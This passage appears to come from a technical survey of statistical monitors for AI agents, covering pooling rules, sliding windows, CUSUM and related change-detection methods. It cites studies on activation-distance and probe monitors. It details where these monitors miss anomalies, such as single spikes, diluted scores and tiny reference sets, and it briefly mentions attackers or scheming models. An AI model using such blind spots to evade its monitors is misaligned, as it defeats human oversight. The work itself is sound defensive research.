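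The ten-step window is still useful because it detects lasting shifts sooner. With a threshold of 3.71 on single scores, a lasting shift of 1 takes about 300 steps on average to trigger an alarm. With the window, each non-overlapping block of ten bad steps has a 29% chance of crossing the threshold, so the average wait is at most about 34 steps. The window is worse at detecting a single bad step. If that step's score averages 4, the single-score rule catches it 61% of the time and the window at most 7% of the time.

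An operator who expects both kinds of anomaly can run both rules and split the permitted false alarms equally between them, which raises both thresholds to 3.89. The chance of catching the spike then falls only from 61% to about 54%, and the upper limit on the average delay in detecting the shift rises only from 34 to 43 steps.

Each added window length raises the thresholds slightly. With four lengths sharing the 5%, they are about 4.06. Scanning every window of every length in a 500-step episode requires 125,250 comparisons and a threshold of 4.94. A lasting shift of 1 reaches that threshold on average after 25 steps, and nobody has to guess its length, but the chance of catching the spike drops to 17%. The monitor also has to keep every score and check more windows at each step. CUSUM, covered in the next section, does a similar search over starting points but stores only one number.

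A monitor that compares windows of different lengths first has to divide each window's mean score by the standard deviation of that mean. Otherwise the maximum will nearly always come from the shortest windows, because their means vary most.

### Four rules on agent activation distances

Naagarajan and Streif directly compare such rules on activation distances in agents. Their test collection, SILENT-Bench, consists of the τ-bench runs described earlier, and they add arithmetic tasks on which more models succeed often enough to supply a reference set. A silent failure is a run that misses its goal without a crash or an error report. The final state of the database decides whether a τ-bench run succeeded, regardless of the agent's closing message. In most of the failures the agent gives up, so the study concerns agents that fail at their work, and an attacker or a scheming model may leave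 a different pattern.

Naagarajan and Streif's reference set again holds only successful runs. Before scoring a successful run, they remove it from the set so that it doesn't help define the normal behaviour they measure it against. They fixed the maximum as their rule in advance, then compared it with the mean, the mean of the three largest scores (top-3) and the last score on 13 datasets. They report the AUROC for ten of these. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and FinQA consists of questions about financial tables. The first column lists the models acting as agents.

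| Dataset | Runs (successes) | Maximum | Mean | Top-3 | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline and retail, Llama 8B | 165 (21) | **0.781** | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.710 |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | 50 (11) | 0.834 | 0.802 | **0.851** | 0.816 |
| τ-bench retail, Llama 8B | 115 (5) | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.413 | **0.482** |
| τ-bench with open-model customer, Llama 8B | 150 (13) | **0.810** | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
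| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 100 (29) | 0.645 | 0.659 | **0.681** | 0.646 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 1,319 (852) | 0.733 | **0.754** | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 24B | 300 (233) | 0.631 | 0.657 | 0.655 | **0.669** |
| GSM8K, Qwen 32B | 300 (256) | 0.809 | 0.840 | **0.853** | 0.656 |
| FinQA, Llama 8B | 191 (58) | 0.726 | **0.766** | 0.765 | 0.758 |
| FinQA, Mistral 24B | 191 (97) | **0.760** | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.690 |

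The maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of the 13 datasets. It did well on several agent sets, most clearly with the open-model customer, where it scored 0.810 and the mean scored 0.651. Top-3 beat it on five of the six arithmetic sets in the table, and its advantage over the maximum was statistically significant on three of all 13 datasets. This pattern fits the anomaly shapes described earlier, in which failed service runs have a spike and wrong answers have several steps with mildly raised scores.

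No rule is best in every row, and the differences are mostly small. Averaged over the ten rows, top-3 and the maximum both score 0.72, the mean 0.71 and the last score 0.67. The maximum is rarely the best rule, but it is never more than 0.044 below the best. The largest gap is 0.085 for top-3, 0.159 for the mean and 0.214 for the last score. An operator who doesn't know what failures will look like therefore has little reason to abandon the maximum. If failures resemble wrong calculations, top-3 looks like the better choice.

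Most of the agent rows have very few successes, which limits both the reference set and the comparison. With 11 successes, the 70B agent's maximum has a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.94, so its 0.017 gap to top-3 means little. The open-model customer set has 13 successes. It uses the same 8B agent and deterministic decoding as the first row, but Qwen 32B plays the customer instead of GPT-4o, and there are somewhat fewer runs. Despite these mostly similar setups, the maximum's lead over the mean grows from 0.02 to 0.16. Because the ranking depends so much on which model plays the customer, it may not hold in another deployment.

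On the retail set, every rule scored below the chance level of 0.5. Only five runs succeeded there, so each success was tested against a normal baseline built from just the other four, which probably made the successes look more unusual than they were. In a later collection with 18 retail successes, again with an open-model customer but with more random variation in the agent's wording, the maximum reached 0.794. The first result is therefore better read as evidence that tiny reference sets are unreliable than as evidence about any of the four rules.

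Removing each success from its own reference also changes the earlier comparison with the classifier that Naagarajan and Streif trained on labelled runs. On the 165 runs in the first row, the activation distance scored 0.842 when the reference included the successes under test and 0.781 when it did not. The classifier scored 0.793, always on runs outside its training data, so the two methods performed about equally when neither had used the run being scored.

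The pooling rule can also affect which type of monitor appears better. On GSM8K with Mistral 24B, a monitor that measures the text's distance from successful runs scored 0.669, while the activation monitor scored 0.631 using its maximum distance. The activation monitor also scored 0.669 when it used the last score instead of the maximum. Naagarajan and Streif kept the maximum anyway, because choosing a rule after seeing which one improves a bad result would not be a fair test.

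As with the 8B agent, picking the highest-scoring step did not beat always picking the last one for the 70B agent on airline tasks (31% against 67% correct). All these comparisons used finished episodes, so they don't measure detection delay, and none directly tested a rolling window or an EWMA.

### The same problem with token probabilities

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, used a different score and found that results depended even more on the pooling rule. They calculated five models' confidence in each action from the probabilities the models assigned to the tokens they generated for it, then tried to predict which tool-use episodes would succeed. They scored each episode by the first, mean, lowest or last confidence across its steps. The lowest confidence corresponds to the highest anomaly score.

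On telephone-support tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, one of these scores had an AUROC of 0.23 using only the first step and 0.73 using the mean over all steps. With GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks, the first step did better, at 0.61 compared with 0.38 for the mean. Many of the margins of error are around 0.10, so small differences are unreliable, but both of these exceed 0.20. The scores are token probabilities, so the numbers don't apply to activation distances, but they do show that it is risky to choose a pooling rule on one model and use it on another without checking.

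### Pooling in trained activation probes

A similar problem arises at a smaller scale with supervised activation probes. A probe scores every token in a text, and a pooling formula combines those scores into one decision about the text. The same formulas can be applied to agent steps, but the measured error rates do not transfer, because the probes are trained on labelled data and score tokens rather than steps.

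In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. To get one score per conversation from the per-token scores, they tried the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens, and two weighted averages. The first weighted average, which they call softmax pooling, gives each score s_i a weight proportional to e^(s_i/φ), so the result approaches the maximum when φ is small and the mean when φ is large. The second, attention pooling, learns the token weights from labelled examples.

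The attention, softmax and mean rules did best, and the last-token rule was consistently poor. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text, which favours rules that use every token. The two maximum-based rules did nearly as well on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may determine the stakes.

Of the two weighted averages, a one-class monitor can use only softmax pooling, because attention needs labelled examples. Softmax pooling can run online by storing two sums, one of the weights and one of the weighted scores. However, many low scores can still dilute a high one. With φ = 1, pooling a single score of 4 with 49 scores of 0 gives 2.1, while pooling it with 499 scores of 0 gives only 0.4.

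*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how dilution affects probes in very long texts. Its probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The long test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, so a 500-token request makes up about 1/1,800 of a typical one. The table gives four of the results.

| Probe and pooling rule | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
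|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, maximum of EWMA, α = 0.5 | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same kind of linear probe, trained with mean pooling, and change the rule only at inference. Switching from the mean to the EWMA cut missed attacks in long prompts from 99.1% to 1.7%, but it raised false alarms in long prompts to 13.6%, while the rate on short ones stayed at about 1%. The researchers had set the thresholds on short prompts, and a maximum over hundreds of thousands of positions has far more chances to exceed them. With α = 0.5, the average also covers only about two tokens, so it barely smooths isolated high scores. The EWMA probe also wrongly flagged 75% of harmless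 multi-turn conversations about security.

The windowed attention probe kept both errors low on long prompts. Part of its advantage may come from its learned weights and more complex architecture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the window. The study examines only inputs, so it doesn't measure detection delay or show whether a monitor could flag a run partway through.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average probe scores over a sliding window of tokens while training a detector of harmful output. Without the averaging, a single token with an unusually high score could flag a whole conversation. A window length chosen for tokens can't be reused for steps, because ten tokens may be less than one tool call, while ten steps would cover many customer-service episodes entirely.

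## How CUSUM accumulates evidence

A sliding window detects a lasting anomaly best when it is exactly as long as the anomaly, which the operator doesn't know in advance. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids choosing a length. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. At each step, the monitor adds the amount by which the score exceeds an allowance k, and it resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative:

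S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with S_0 = 0

Here x_t is the step score after the operator has centred and scaled it, and the monitor raises an alarm when S_t ≥ h.

### From a likelihood ratio to a running sum

Suppose the operator knew how scores are distributed on normal steps, with density f₀, and on abnormal steps, with density f₁. The evidence in one score is then its log-likelihood ratio:

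ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x)/f₀(x) )

A score three times as likely on abnormal steps as on normal ones contributes a log-likelihood ratio of ln 3, or about 1.1, and a score three times as likely on normal steps contributes −1.1. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) builds CUSUM on the fact that the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the onset and positive on average afterwards.

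If steps are independent, the evidence that misbehaviour began at step j and has continued since is the sum ℓ(x_j) + … + ℓ(x_t). The monitor doesn't know j, so it takes the largest sum over all possible starting points, or zero if every sum is negative. Recomputing all these sums at every step is unnecessary. A new score adds the same amount to every earlier candidate, so the best of them stays the best, and the only new candidate is the current step itself. This gives

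W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ(x_t))

A reset therefore means that no starting point so far fits the scores better than assuming that no change has occurred. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the same maximum over starting points to the steps of a model's written reasoning.

A one-class monitor has no examples of misbehaviour from which to estimate f₁. The usual substitute is to assume that misbehaviour raises the average score by δ standard deviations and changes nothing else. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, the log-likelihood ratio is then

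ℓ(x) = δ(x − δ/2)

Dividing both the increment and the alarm level by δ gives Page's form, in which the increment is x − k with k = δ/2. The operator then needs only a value for δ, the size of shift the monitor should detect fastest, rather than a density for misbehaviour. With labelled examples, the operator can measure the average scores for normal behaviour and misbehaviour and place k halfway between them, as Itkin does for hallucinated text.

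### Eight steps by hand

The following invented scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal steps. The onset is at step 4, and CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x_t | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| x_t − k | −0.1 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| S_t | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 | **6.2** |

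At step 1 the sum would be −0.1, so the monitor resets it to zero. The slightly high score at step 2 raises it to 0.7, and the low score at step 3 brings it back to zero. The sum climbs from step 4 and passes 5 at step 8, four steps after the onset. The highest single score is 2.3, about the maximum in a typical healthy 50-step episode, so a threshold of 3.08 on individual scores would not have raised an alarm.

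The allowance k lowers the sum by 0.5 per normal step on average, so the sum is exactly zero after about half of all normal steps. If a lasting shift is smaller than k, the sum still tends to fall, and the monitor detects the shift only when random variation raises the sum past the threshold.

The reset matters most when an agent has behaved well for a long time. Without it, the sum would average −25 after 50 normal steps. A shift of 1 adds only 0.5 per step, so the agent could misbehave for another 50 steps before the sum returned to zero. The running mean has the same weakness. With the reset, S_t is never below zero when an attack begins, so a long harmless record can't offset the anomalous scores that follow.

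### Preparing activation distances for summing

A raw activation distance is positive on every step and lies near 1 on normal ones. If a monitor used it directly as the CUSUM score and subtracted k = 0.5, each normal step would add about 0.5 to the sum, and a healthy agent would reach the threshold h = 5 around step 10. CUSUM works only if the average score is below k on normal steps and above k after the onset.

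The simplest preparation is to standardise the distance:

x_t = (z_t − m)/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of z_t over normal steps. They describe the finished score, unlike the per-coordinate μ and σ that go into computing it. By construction m is close to 1, but the operator has to measure s. If the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state were independent and normally distributed, s would be only about 0.011. Coordinates that move together make it larger, by an amount that differs between models and tasks.

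The operator should compute m and s from successful runs that were not used to compute μ and σ, because the steps used to compute μ and σ will look closer to normal than new steps do. Dubey (2026) takes this precaution in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measuring the scale of a monitor's prediction errors on held-out healthy runs. That monitor uses agent telemetry (output text, token uncertainty and action records), not activations.

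An operator can also leave the distance in raw units and include the centring in the allowance, which becomes m + sδ/2. The alarm level then becomes hs. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) used raw units for simulated robots and control tasks. Its score was the error in predicting the next observations, which is never negative. The allowance was 0.0018 and the alarm level was 0.01. These values depend on the score's scale, so an operator can't reuse them for another monitor.

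Standardising fixes the centre and spread but not the shape. Distances often have a long upper tail, and the formulas below assume a normal distribution. Ranks avoid this problem. If r of the N reference scores are at least as high as z_t, then

p_t = (r + ½)/(N + 1)

is roughly the share of normal steps that score this high, and x_t = Φ⁻¹(1 − p_t) converts it to a normal score, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With 1,280 reference steps, the highest possible value is 3.36. A step slightly above everything in the reference set then counts as much as one far above it, because the reference set contains no information about how rare such scores are.

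### Clipping extreme scores

A single score of h + k = 5.5 or more triggers a CUSUM alarm. Normally distributed scores almost never get that high, but real ones may. Suppose one in every 200 legitimate steps is unusual enough to score 6. Each of these steps raises a false alarm, so the ARL cannot exceed 200, even if the formula for normally distributed scores gives a higher value.

Clipping replaces x_t with min(x_t, c). With c = 3 and k = 0.5, no step adds more than 2.5, so an alarm needs at least two high steps. Ranks have the same effect because their scores cannot exceed 3.36. The operator should clip before computing m and s. Otherwise, if one normal step in 200 scores 20, those steps raise the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.7, and a real shift of 1 shrinks to 0.6, barely above k.

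Dubey's monitor shows how large unclipped sums can grow. At each step, it takes the largest standardised prediction error, squares it, standardises the result and feeds it to a CUSUM. Squaring turns an error of 10 into 100, and in real agent runs the plotted sums span twelve orders of magnitude. This is harmless if the first alarm ends the episode. But if a reviewer dismisses an alarm when S_t is one million, it would take about two million normal steps to bring the sum back down, so the operator has to reset it by hand.

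Clipping makes the monitor less sensitive to a single very bad step, which CUSUM already detects poorly.

### Run length and delay

Siegmund's approximation gives the average run length for independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1. In the form that Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, presents, it is

ARL ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1)/(2k²), with b = h + 1.166

The sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots h, and the added 1.166 corrects for this. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, b and 2kb are both 6.166, so the ARL is (476.3 − 7.2)/0.5, or about 938 steps.

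The same formula gives the average number of steps to an alarm after a sustained shift of δ. The shift adds δ to every increment, which is the same as lowering the allowance from k to k − δ. For δ = 1 the allowance becomes −0.5, and the formula gives (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5 = 10.3 steps. This count includes the onset step, so the detection delay τ − θ is one step shorter.

The approximation is close to the numerically computed values of 930.89 and 10.38 that SAS, a statistical software company, publishes for this case. Knoth's (2024) R package, *Statistical Process Control*, computes the corresponding values for other settings, as well as quantiles of the run length.

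Raising h makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only slightly. Raising it from 5 to 6 multiplies the ARL by 2.7, to 2,553 steps, but adds only two steps to the time needed to detect a shift of 1. The ARL grows exponentially with h because a false alarm requires the sum to climb against its downward drift. After the onset, the sum climbs at a steady average rate, so the delay grows in proportion to h.

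The choice of k matters mainly for shifts far from the target. SAS's tables include two settings with nearly the same ARL, k = 0.25 with h = 8 (737 steps) and k = 1 with h = 2.5 (716 steps). On average, they detect a shift of 1 after 11.4 and 13.4 steps respectively, a shift of 0.5 after 29 and 68 steps, and a shift of 3 after 3.5 and 1.9 steps. An operator whose guess for δ is off by a factor of two therefore loses little detection speed.

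Errors in m and s matter more, because the monitor adds them up at every step. If m is too low by 0.2 standard deviations, normal scores average 0.2 instead of 0, which lowers the effective allowance to 0.3 and the ARL from about 940 to 200. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the estimated one, the ARL falls to about 230. Errors of this size are plausible with small reference sets. In the extreme case where all steps of a run score alike, m has a standard error of 0.22 when estimated from 21 successful runs. The 3.08 threshold on single scores is less sensitive to errors in m, and the same error of 0.2 would halve its ARL.

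### CUSUM against a plain threshold

With no shift, a plain threshold of 3.08 has an average run length (ARL) of 966 steps before it raises an alarm, close to that of CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The table compares their ARLs, with the shift measured in standard deviations. The CUSUM values come from SAS, and each plain-threshold value is one divided by the chance that a single step crosses the threshold.

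| Sustained shift | None | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Plain threshold | 966 | 202 | 53 | 17.5 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

CUSUM detects shifts of 0.5 and 1 about five times as fast as the plain threshold. Its advantage shrinks as the shift grows, and from a shift of about 3 the plain threshold is faster, because single scores already cross it about half the time.

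CUSUM also helps with slow drift. If the average score rises by 0.1 per step, the increments turn positive after the fifth step and the sum reaches 5 about 15 steps after the drift began. By then the plain threshold has detected the drift in only about a quarter of episodes.

For a spike, by contrast, the plain threshold works better than CUSUM. If one bad step scores 4 on average, with the usual standard deviation of 1, the plain threshold catches it 82% of the time. Under CUSUM, that step adds 3.5 on average, so a sum that starts at zero reaches 5 immediately in only 7% of cases. CUSUM can also catch the spike if the sum was already a little above zero or if the next few normal steps push it past 5, but it still misses about two times in three.

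The plain threshold is a special case of CUSUM, as Bourazas points out. If h is zero, the sum triggers an alarm as soon as one score exceeds k. A threshold of 3.08 is therefore a CUSUM with h = 0 and k = 3.08. Since k = δ/2, it suits a sustained shift of about 6 standard deviations.

Quality engineers often run both rules together. To keep the combined ARL near 940, an operator can give each rule an ARL of about 1,880 by setting h = 5.69 for CUSUM and a threshold of 3.27 for single scores. These higher thresholds raise CUSUM's average time to detect a shift of 1 from 10.3 to 11.7 steps and lower the single-score rule's chance of detecting the spike from 82% to 77%.

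### Lorden's bound and what "optimal" means

Lorden's result of 1971 gives the shortest delay that any rule can achieve when false alarms are very rare. If a rule's ARL is at least γ, its worst-case average delay is at least about

ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, equal to the average of ℓ(x) on abnormal steps. For normal scores with a shift of δ, D is δ²/2.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains how Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every step, because its sum is the largest over all starting points. Each test adds up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting point and raises an alarm at ln γ. When nothing is wrong, a single test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever raising an alarm. Lorden proved that the first alarm from all the tests then comes, on average, no earlier than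 step γ. After the onset, each step adds D on average, so reaching ln γ takes about (ln γ)/D steps. The harder part of the proof shows that no other rule can do better as γ grows.

The guarantee on false alarms is conservative. With δ = 1, an alarm level of 5 guarantees an ARL of at least e⁵ ≈ 148, but the actual ARL is about 940.

At the run lengths that agent monitors use, Lorden's formula shows how delay scales with ln γ and D, but the actual delay can be shorter than the formula gives, because it leaves out terms that become negligible only as γ goes to infinity. For an ARL of 938 and a shift of 1, the formula gives 6.84/0.5 = 13.7 steps, but CUSUM needs only 10.3. At an ARL of one million, the formula gives 27.6 steps and CUSUM needs about 24.

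Itkin extends this scaling to scores that are not log-likelihood ratios, such as activation distances. The delay is then roughly ln(ARL)/I, where I is the information rate of the score. Let Y be the increment x − k, and let ω be the positive number for which e^(ωY) averages 1 on normal steps. Then I is ω times the average of Y on abnormal steps. It never exceeds D, and it equals D only if the score is a linear function of the log-likelihood ratio. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves I unchanged. For nearly normal scores with k halfway between the two averages, I is δ²/2, so halving the separation δ between normal and abnormal steps quadruples the delay. A better step score can therefore shorten the delay far more than fine adjustments to k and h.

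Fifteen years after Lorden, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's worst-case criterion for every ARL, not only in the limit. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this criterion as the longest average delay that a rule allows, however the scores behaved before the change. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves the sum at zero when misbehaviour begins. The criterion has to be a worst case because, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky note, no rule with a given ARL has the shortest delay for every possible onset.

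The proof assumes that the scores are independent, that their distributions before and after the onset are known, and that the change lasts. Agent monitors don't fully satisfy any of these assumptions. With a one-class monitor, the distribution after the onset is a guess, and a spike is a change that doesn't last.

The best rule depends on the goal. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false-alarm rate, a threshold on the latest score's likelihood ratio maximises the chance of raising the alarm at the exact step where the change occurs. This rule suits an operator who is mainly worried about a single irreversible action.

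### From run length to episodes

When the alarm level is high, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, so a healthy episode of T steps has a false-alarm rate of about

1 − e^(−T/ARL)

With an ARL of 938 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5.2% over 50 steps and 41% over 500. Most false alarms come earlier than the average because the median of an exponential distribution is 0.69 times its mean. SigmaXL, a statistical software company, reports a simulated median of 255 steps for a CUSUM with an ARL of about 370.

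For a 5% false-alarm rate over 500-step episodes, the formula gives an ARL of 9,750 steps, which requires a threshold of h = 7.33. CUSUM then detects a shift of 1 in about 15 steps. The scan of all window lengths took about 25 steps at the same episode rate, though its threshold was stricter than necessary.

The exponential formula overestimates false alarms in short episodes because the sum starts at zero and needs time to climb. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the formula predicts false alarms in 0.53% of healthy five-step episodes, but summing the probabilities over every possible run of steps gives an upper bound of 0.12%. The overestimate leads the operator to set h higher than necessary, which delays detection when short episodes already leave little time for it. For ten-step episodes at a 5% false alarm rate, the formula calls for an ARL of about 195 and an h of about 3.5. Detecting a shift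 of 1 then takes about seven steps, so the shift would have to begin in the first few steps to be detected before the episode ends. The operator can find a lower and more accurate h by running CUSUM on whole healthy episodes, which also avoids assuming that the scores are independent and normally distributed.

Setting S_0 above zero, often at h/2, gives CUSUM a head start, which speeds up the detection of misbehaviour that begins at the first step. In 1982 calculations by Lucas and Crosier, cited by the statistical software maker JMP, the average time to detect a shift of 1 that begins at the first step falls from about 10 steps to 6 with S_0 = 2.5, while the ARL when nothing is wrong falls only from about 940 to 900.

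The small change in ARL understates the head start's effect on agent monitors, because they restart with every episode, while a factory process may run for months after a single start. In about 4% of healthy episodes, a sum that starts at 2.5 reaches the threshold of 5 before it first falls to zero. The head start raises the false-alarm rate in 50-step episodes from about 5% to roughly 9%.

### Variants for unknown onsets and shift sizes

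The Shiryaev–Roberts rule replaces CUSUM's maximum over starting points with a sum. It adds the likelihood ratios themselves instead of taking the largest of their logarithms:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) e^(ℓ(x_t)), with R_0 = 0

The likelihood ratio averages 1 on normal steps, so R_t grows by exactly 1 per normal step on average. Raising an alarm when R_t ≥ A therefore guarantees an ARL of at least A, without any correction for overshoot. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that CUSUM is optimal for Lorden's worst case, while Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for a delay averaged over all possible onsets. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, CUSUM detects early changes sooner and Shiryaev–Roberts detects late changes sooner. Most agent episodes are short, which slightly favours CUSUM.

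Both rules need a value for δ. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) avoids this by also maximising over the size of the shift. For normal scores with standard deviation 1, the best-fitting shift over the last w steps is simply their average, and the statistic becomes

G_t = max over w of (x_{t−w+1} + … + x_t)² / (2w)

counting only windows whose sum is positive. This is the scan over windows of every length from the previous section, in different units, and the threshold of 4.94 used there corresponds to G_t = 12.2. Xie and colleagues name the lack of a simple recursion as the main drawback of GLR. The extra cost matters for sensors that produce thousands of readings per second, but over a 500-step agent episode it is far less work than a single call to the language model. Another option is to run a few CUSUMs side by side with different values of k, which needs only one stored number for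 each.

The rules so far react only to high scores. An agent stuck in a loop might produce unusually low ones if it keeps returning to a state near the centre of the reference set. A second CUSUM that adds up −x_t − k would detect this. The false-alarm rates of the two sums add, so each sum needs twice the combined ARL. For a combined ARL of 200 with k = 0.5, Bourazas gives an h of 4.17 for each sum, compared with 3.50 for a single sum.

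### The last reset as an estimate of the onset

CUSUM also estimates when the trouble began. The estimate is the step after the sum was last at zero, the starting point that best explains the scores up to the alarm. In the eight-step example, the last zero is at step 3, so the estimate is step 4, the true onset. A reviewer can start reading there instead of at step 5, which has the highest score.

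The estimate can be too early or too late. About half the time, the sum is already above zero when misbehaviour begins, so the last reset comes before the onset, usually by a few steps. A low score soon after the onset can cause another reset and make the estimate too late. Slow drift makes late estimates likely. If the average score rises by 0.1 per step and k is 0.5, the first four steps of the drift still lower the sum on average, so the last reset often comes after the drift has begun.

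## What CUSUM has achieved on language-model and agent data

No published study appears to have run CUSUM on activation distances over whole agent episodes. Xu and colleagues measure such distances in agents but judge each round separately. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reads an agent's activations at several rounds and abandons episodes that will probably fail, but it uses trained probes and a series of pass-or-stop gates.

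Researchers have mostly applied CUSUM to language-model scores other than activation anomaly scores. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses it to detect when a model becomes confident of its answer. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) flags adversarial prompts by summing standardised token entropies, which measure the model's uncertainty about each next token. It mainly uses an allowance of k = 0, though k = −0.5 gave better results on all six models. With either allowance, normal tokens don't pull the sum down, so a high total may partly reflect a long prompt.

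The closest evidence comes from two single-author preprints, neither of which used the language model's activations. Itkin measured detection delay on text tokens, and Dubey monitored agent episodes through telemetry.

### Delay and recall on hallucinated text

Itkin used RAGTruth, a collection of generated texts in which people marked the hallucinated passages, so the token where each passage starts is known. Of the 2,700 texts in the test set, 943 contain at least one hallucinated passage. Each token has 33 features, which cover text statistics, entailment (whether one text follows from another) and the generating model's log-probabilities. The detectors learned from labelled texts, an advantage that a one-class monitor doesn't have.

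The table compares five detectors at an ARL of 100 tokens. The delay covers only the onsets that each detector caught.

| Detector | How it works | Average delay in tokens | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian CUSUM | Sums log-likelihood ratios from fitted normal distributions | about 41 | not reported |
| Linear classifier | Scores each token alone | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier | Scores each token alone, using boosted decision trees | 17.9 | 40% |
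| Recurrent network, plain threshold | Carries a memory from token to token | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | Sums the network's scores | **11.5** | 24% |

The recurrent CUSUM is the fastest when it catches an onset, but it catches the fewest onsets of the four detectors with a reported recall. Misses raise the censored delays to the 56 to 66 tokens mentioned earlier, and counting them could reverse the ranking by speed. If 75 tokens remained after every onset, the censored delay would be about 60 tokens for the recurrent CUSUM and 52 for the nonlinear classifier, which has no memory.

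In these experiments, an alarm before the onset counts as a miss. This probably explains why the recurrent CUSUM's recall rises from 19% to 32% when the ARL goes from 50 to 200 tokens. A stricter threshold normally lowers recall, but here it also prevents early alarms that would have counted as misses.

An alarm long after the onset still counts as a detection, so some of the recall may be due to chance. In a 125-token text with the onset after token 50, an alarm that sounds at random with a probability of 1% per token would detect the onset 32% of the time, with an average delay of 32 tokens. The linear classifier's recall and delay are almost the same. This suggests that the linear baseline is very weak, although the comparison is rough because real false alarms cluster in certain texts. The recurrent CUSUM's delay of 11.5 tokens is well below the delay expected by chance.

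Hallucinated passages in RAGTruth average about 11 tokens, so a detector that needs 31 tokens to raise an alarm often does so after the first passage has ended. CUSUM theory assumes a lasting change, which these data often lack.

The Gaussian CUSUM has the worst delay even though it follows the textbook formula. It treats the 33 features as independent and normally distributed, and Itkin found that using more features made it worse, since each one added its own modelling error. The activation distance used by Naagarajan and Streif also ignores correlations among its thousands of coordinates.

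### How much accumulation contributes

The gap between the linear classifier and the recurrent CUSUM is 19.3 tokens, and memory may not account for all of it. Itkin split the gap into three steps, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Delay before and after | Saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear to nonlinear token score | 30.8 → 17.9 | 12.9 | 8.8 to 17.0 |
| Plain threshold to CUSUM, same nonlinear score | 17.9 → 13.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
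| Nonlinear score to recurrent network, both with CUSUM | 13.4 → 11.5 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |

About two thirds of the saving comes from a better score for each token, and just under a quarter comes from accumulation. The saving from the last step could be noise. When Itkin retrained the models with five random seeds, accumulation saved 3.4 tokens on average (standard deviation 0.7), so this saving doesn't depend on one favorable training run. CUSUM also saved 4.5 tokens when he applied it to the linear score.

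The second row is the most useful for a designer of agent monitors because it compares aggregation rules on the same score. CUSUM reduced the detection delay by a quarter, from 17.9 to 13.4 tokens. These delays cover only the onsets that were caught, so they don't show whether CUSUM also changed how many were caught.

### Why rescaling a score cannot speed up detection

Itkin estimates that the features of hallucinated and faithful tokens differ by D = 3.5 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). Lorden's lower bound on detection delay is then ln 100/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. A second estimate of D, 2.8 nats, raises the bound to 1.6 tokens. Both bounds are probably too low because they treat tokens as independent, but the recurrent CUSUM takes about nine times as long as the 1.3-token bound.

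Most of this gap comes from the score. Its information rate I, which replaces D when the score is not a true log-likelihood ratio, is only 0.78 nats per token. That alone raises the predicted delay to ln 100/0.78 = 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to short detection times and strongly correlated scores, which make the formula inaccurate.

He also finds that compressing 33 features into one number reduces the information by a factor of about four, and summing that number with CUSUM loses only about another tenth. On these data, even a perfect aggregation rule could therefore gain little unless the score improved.

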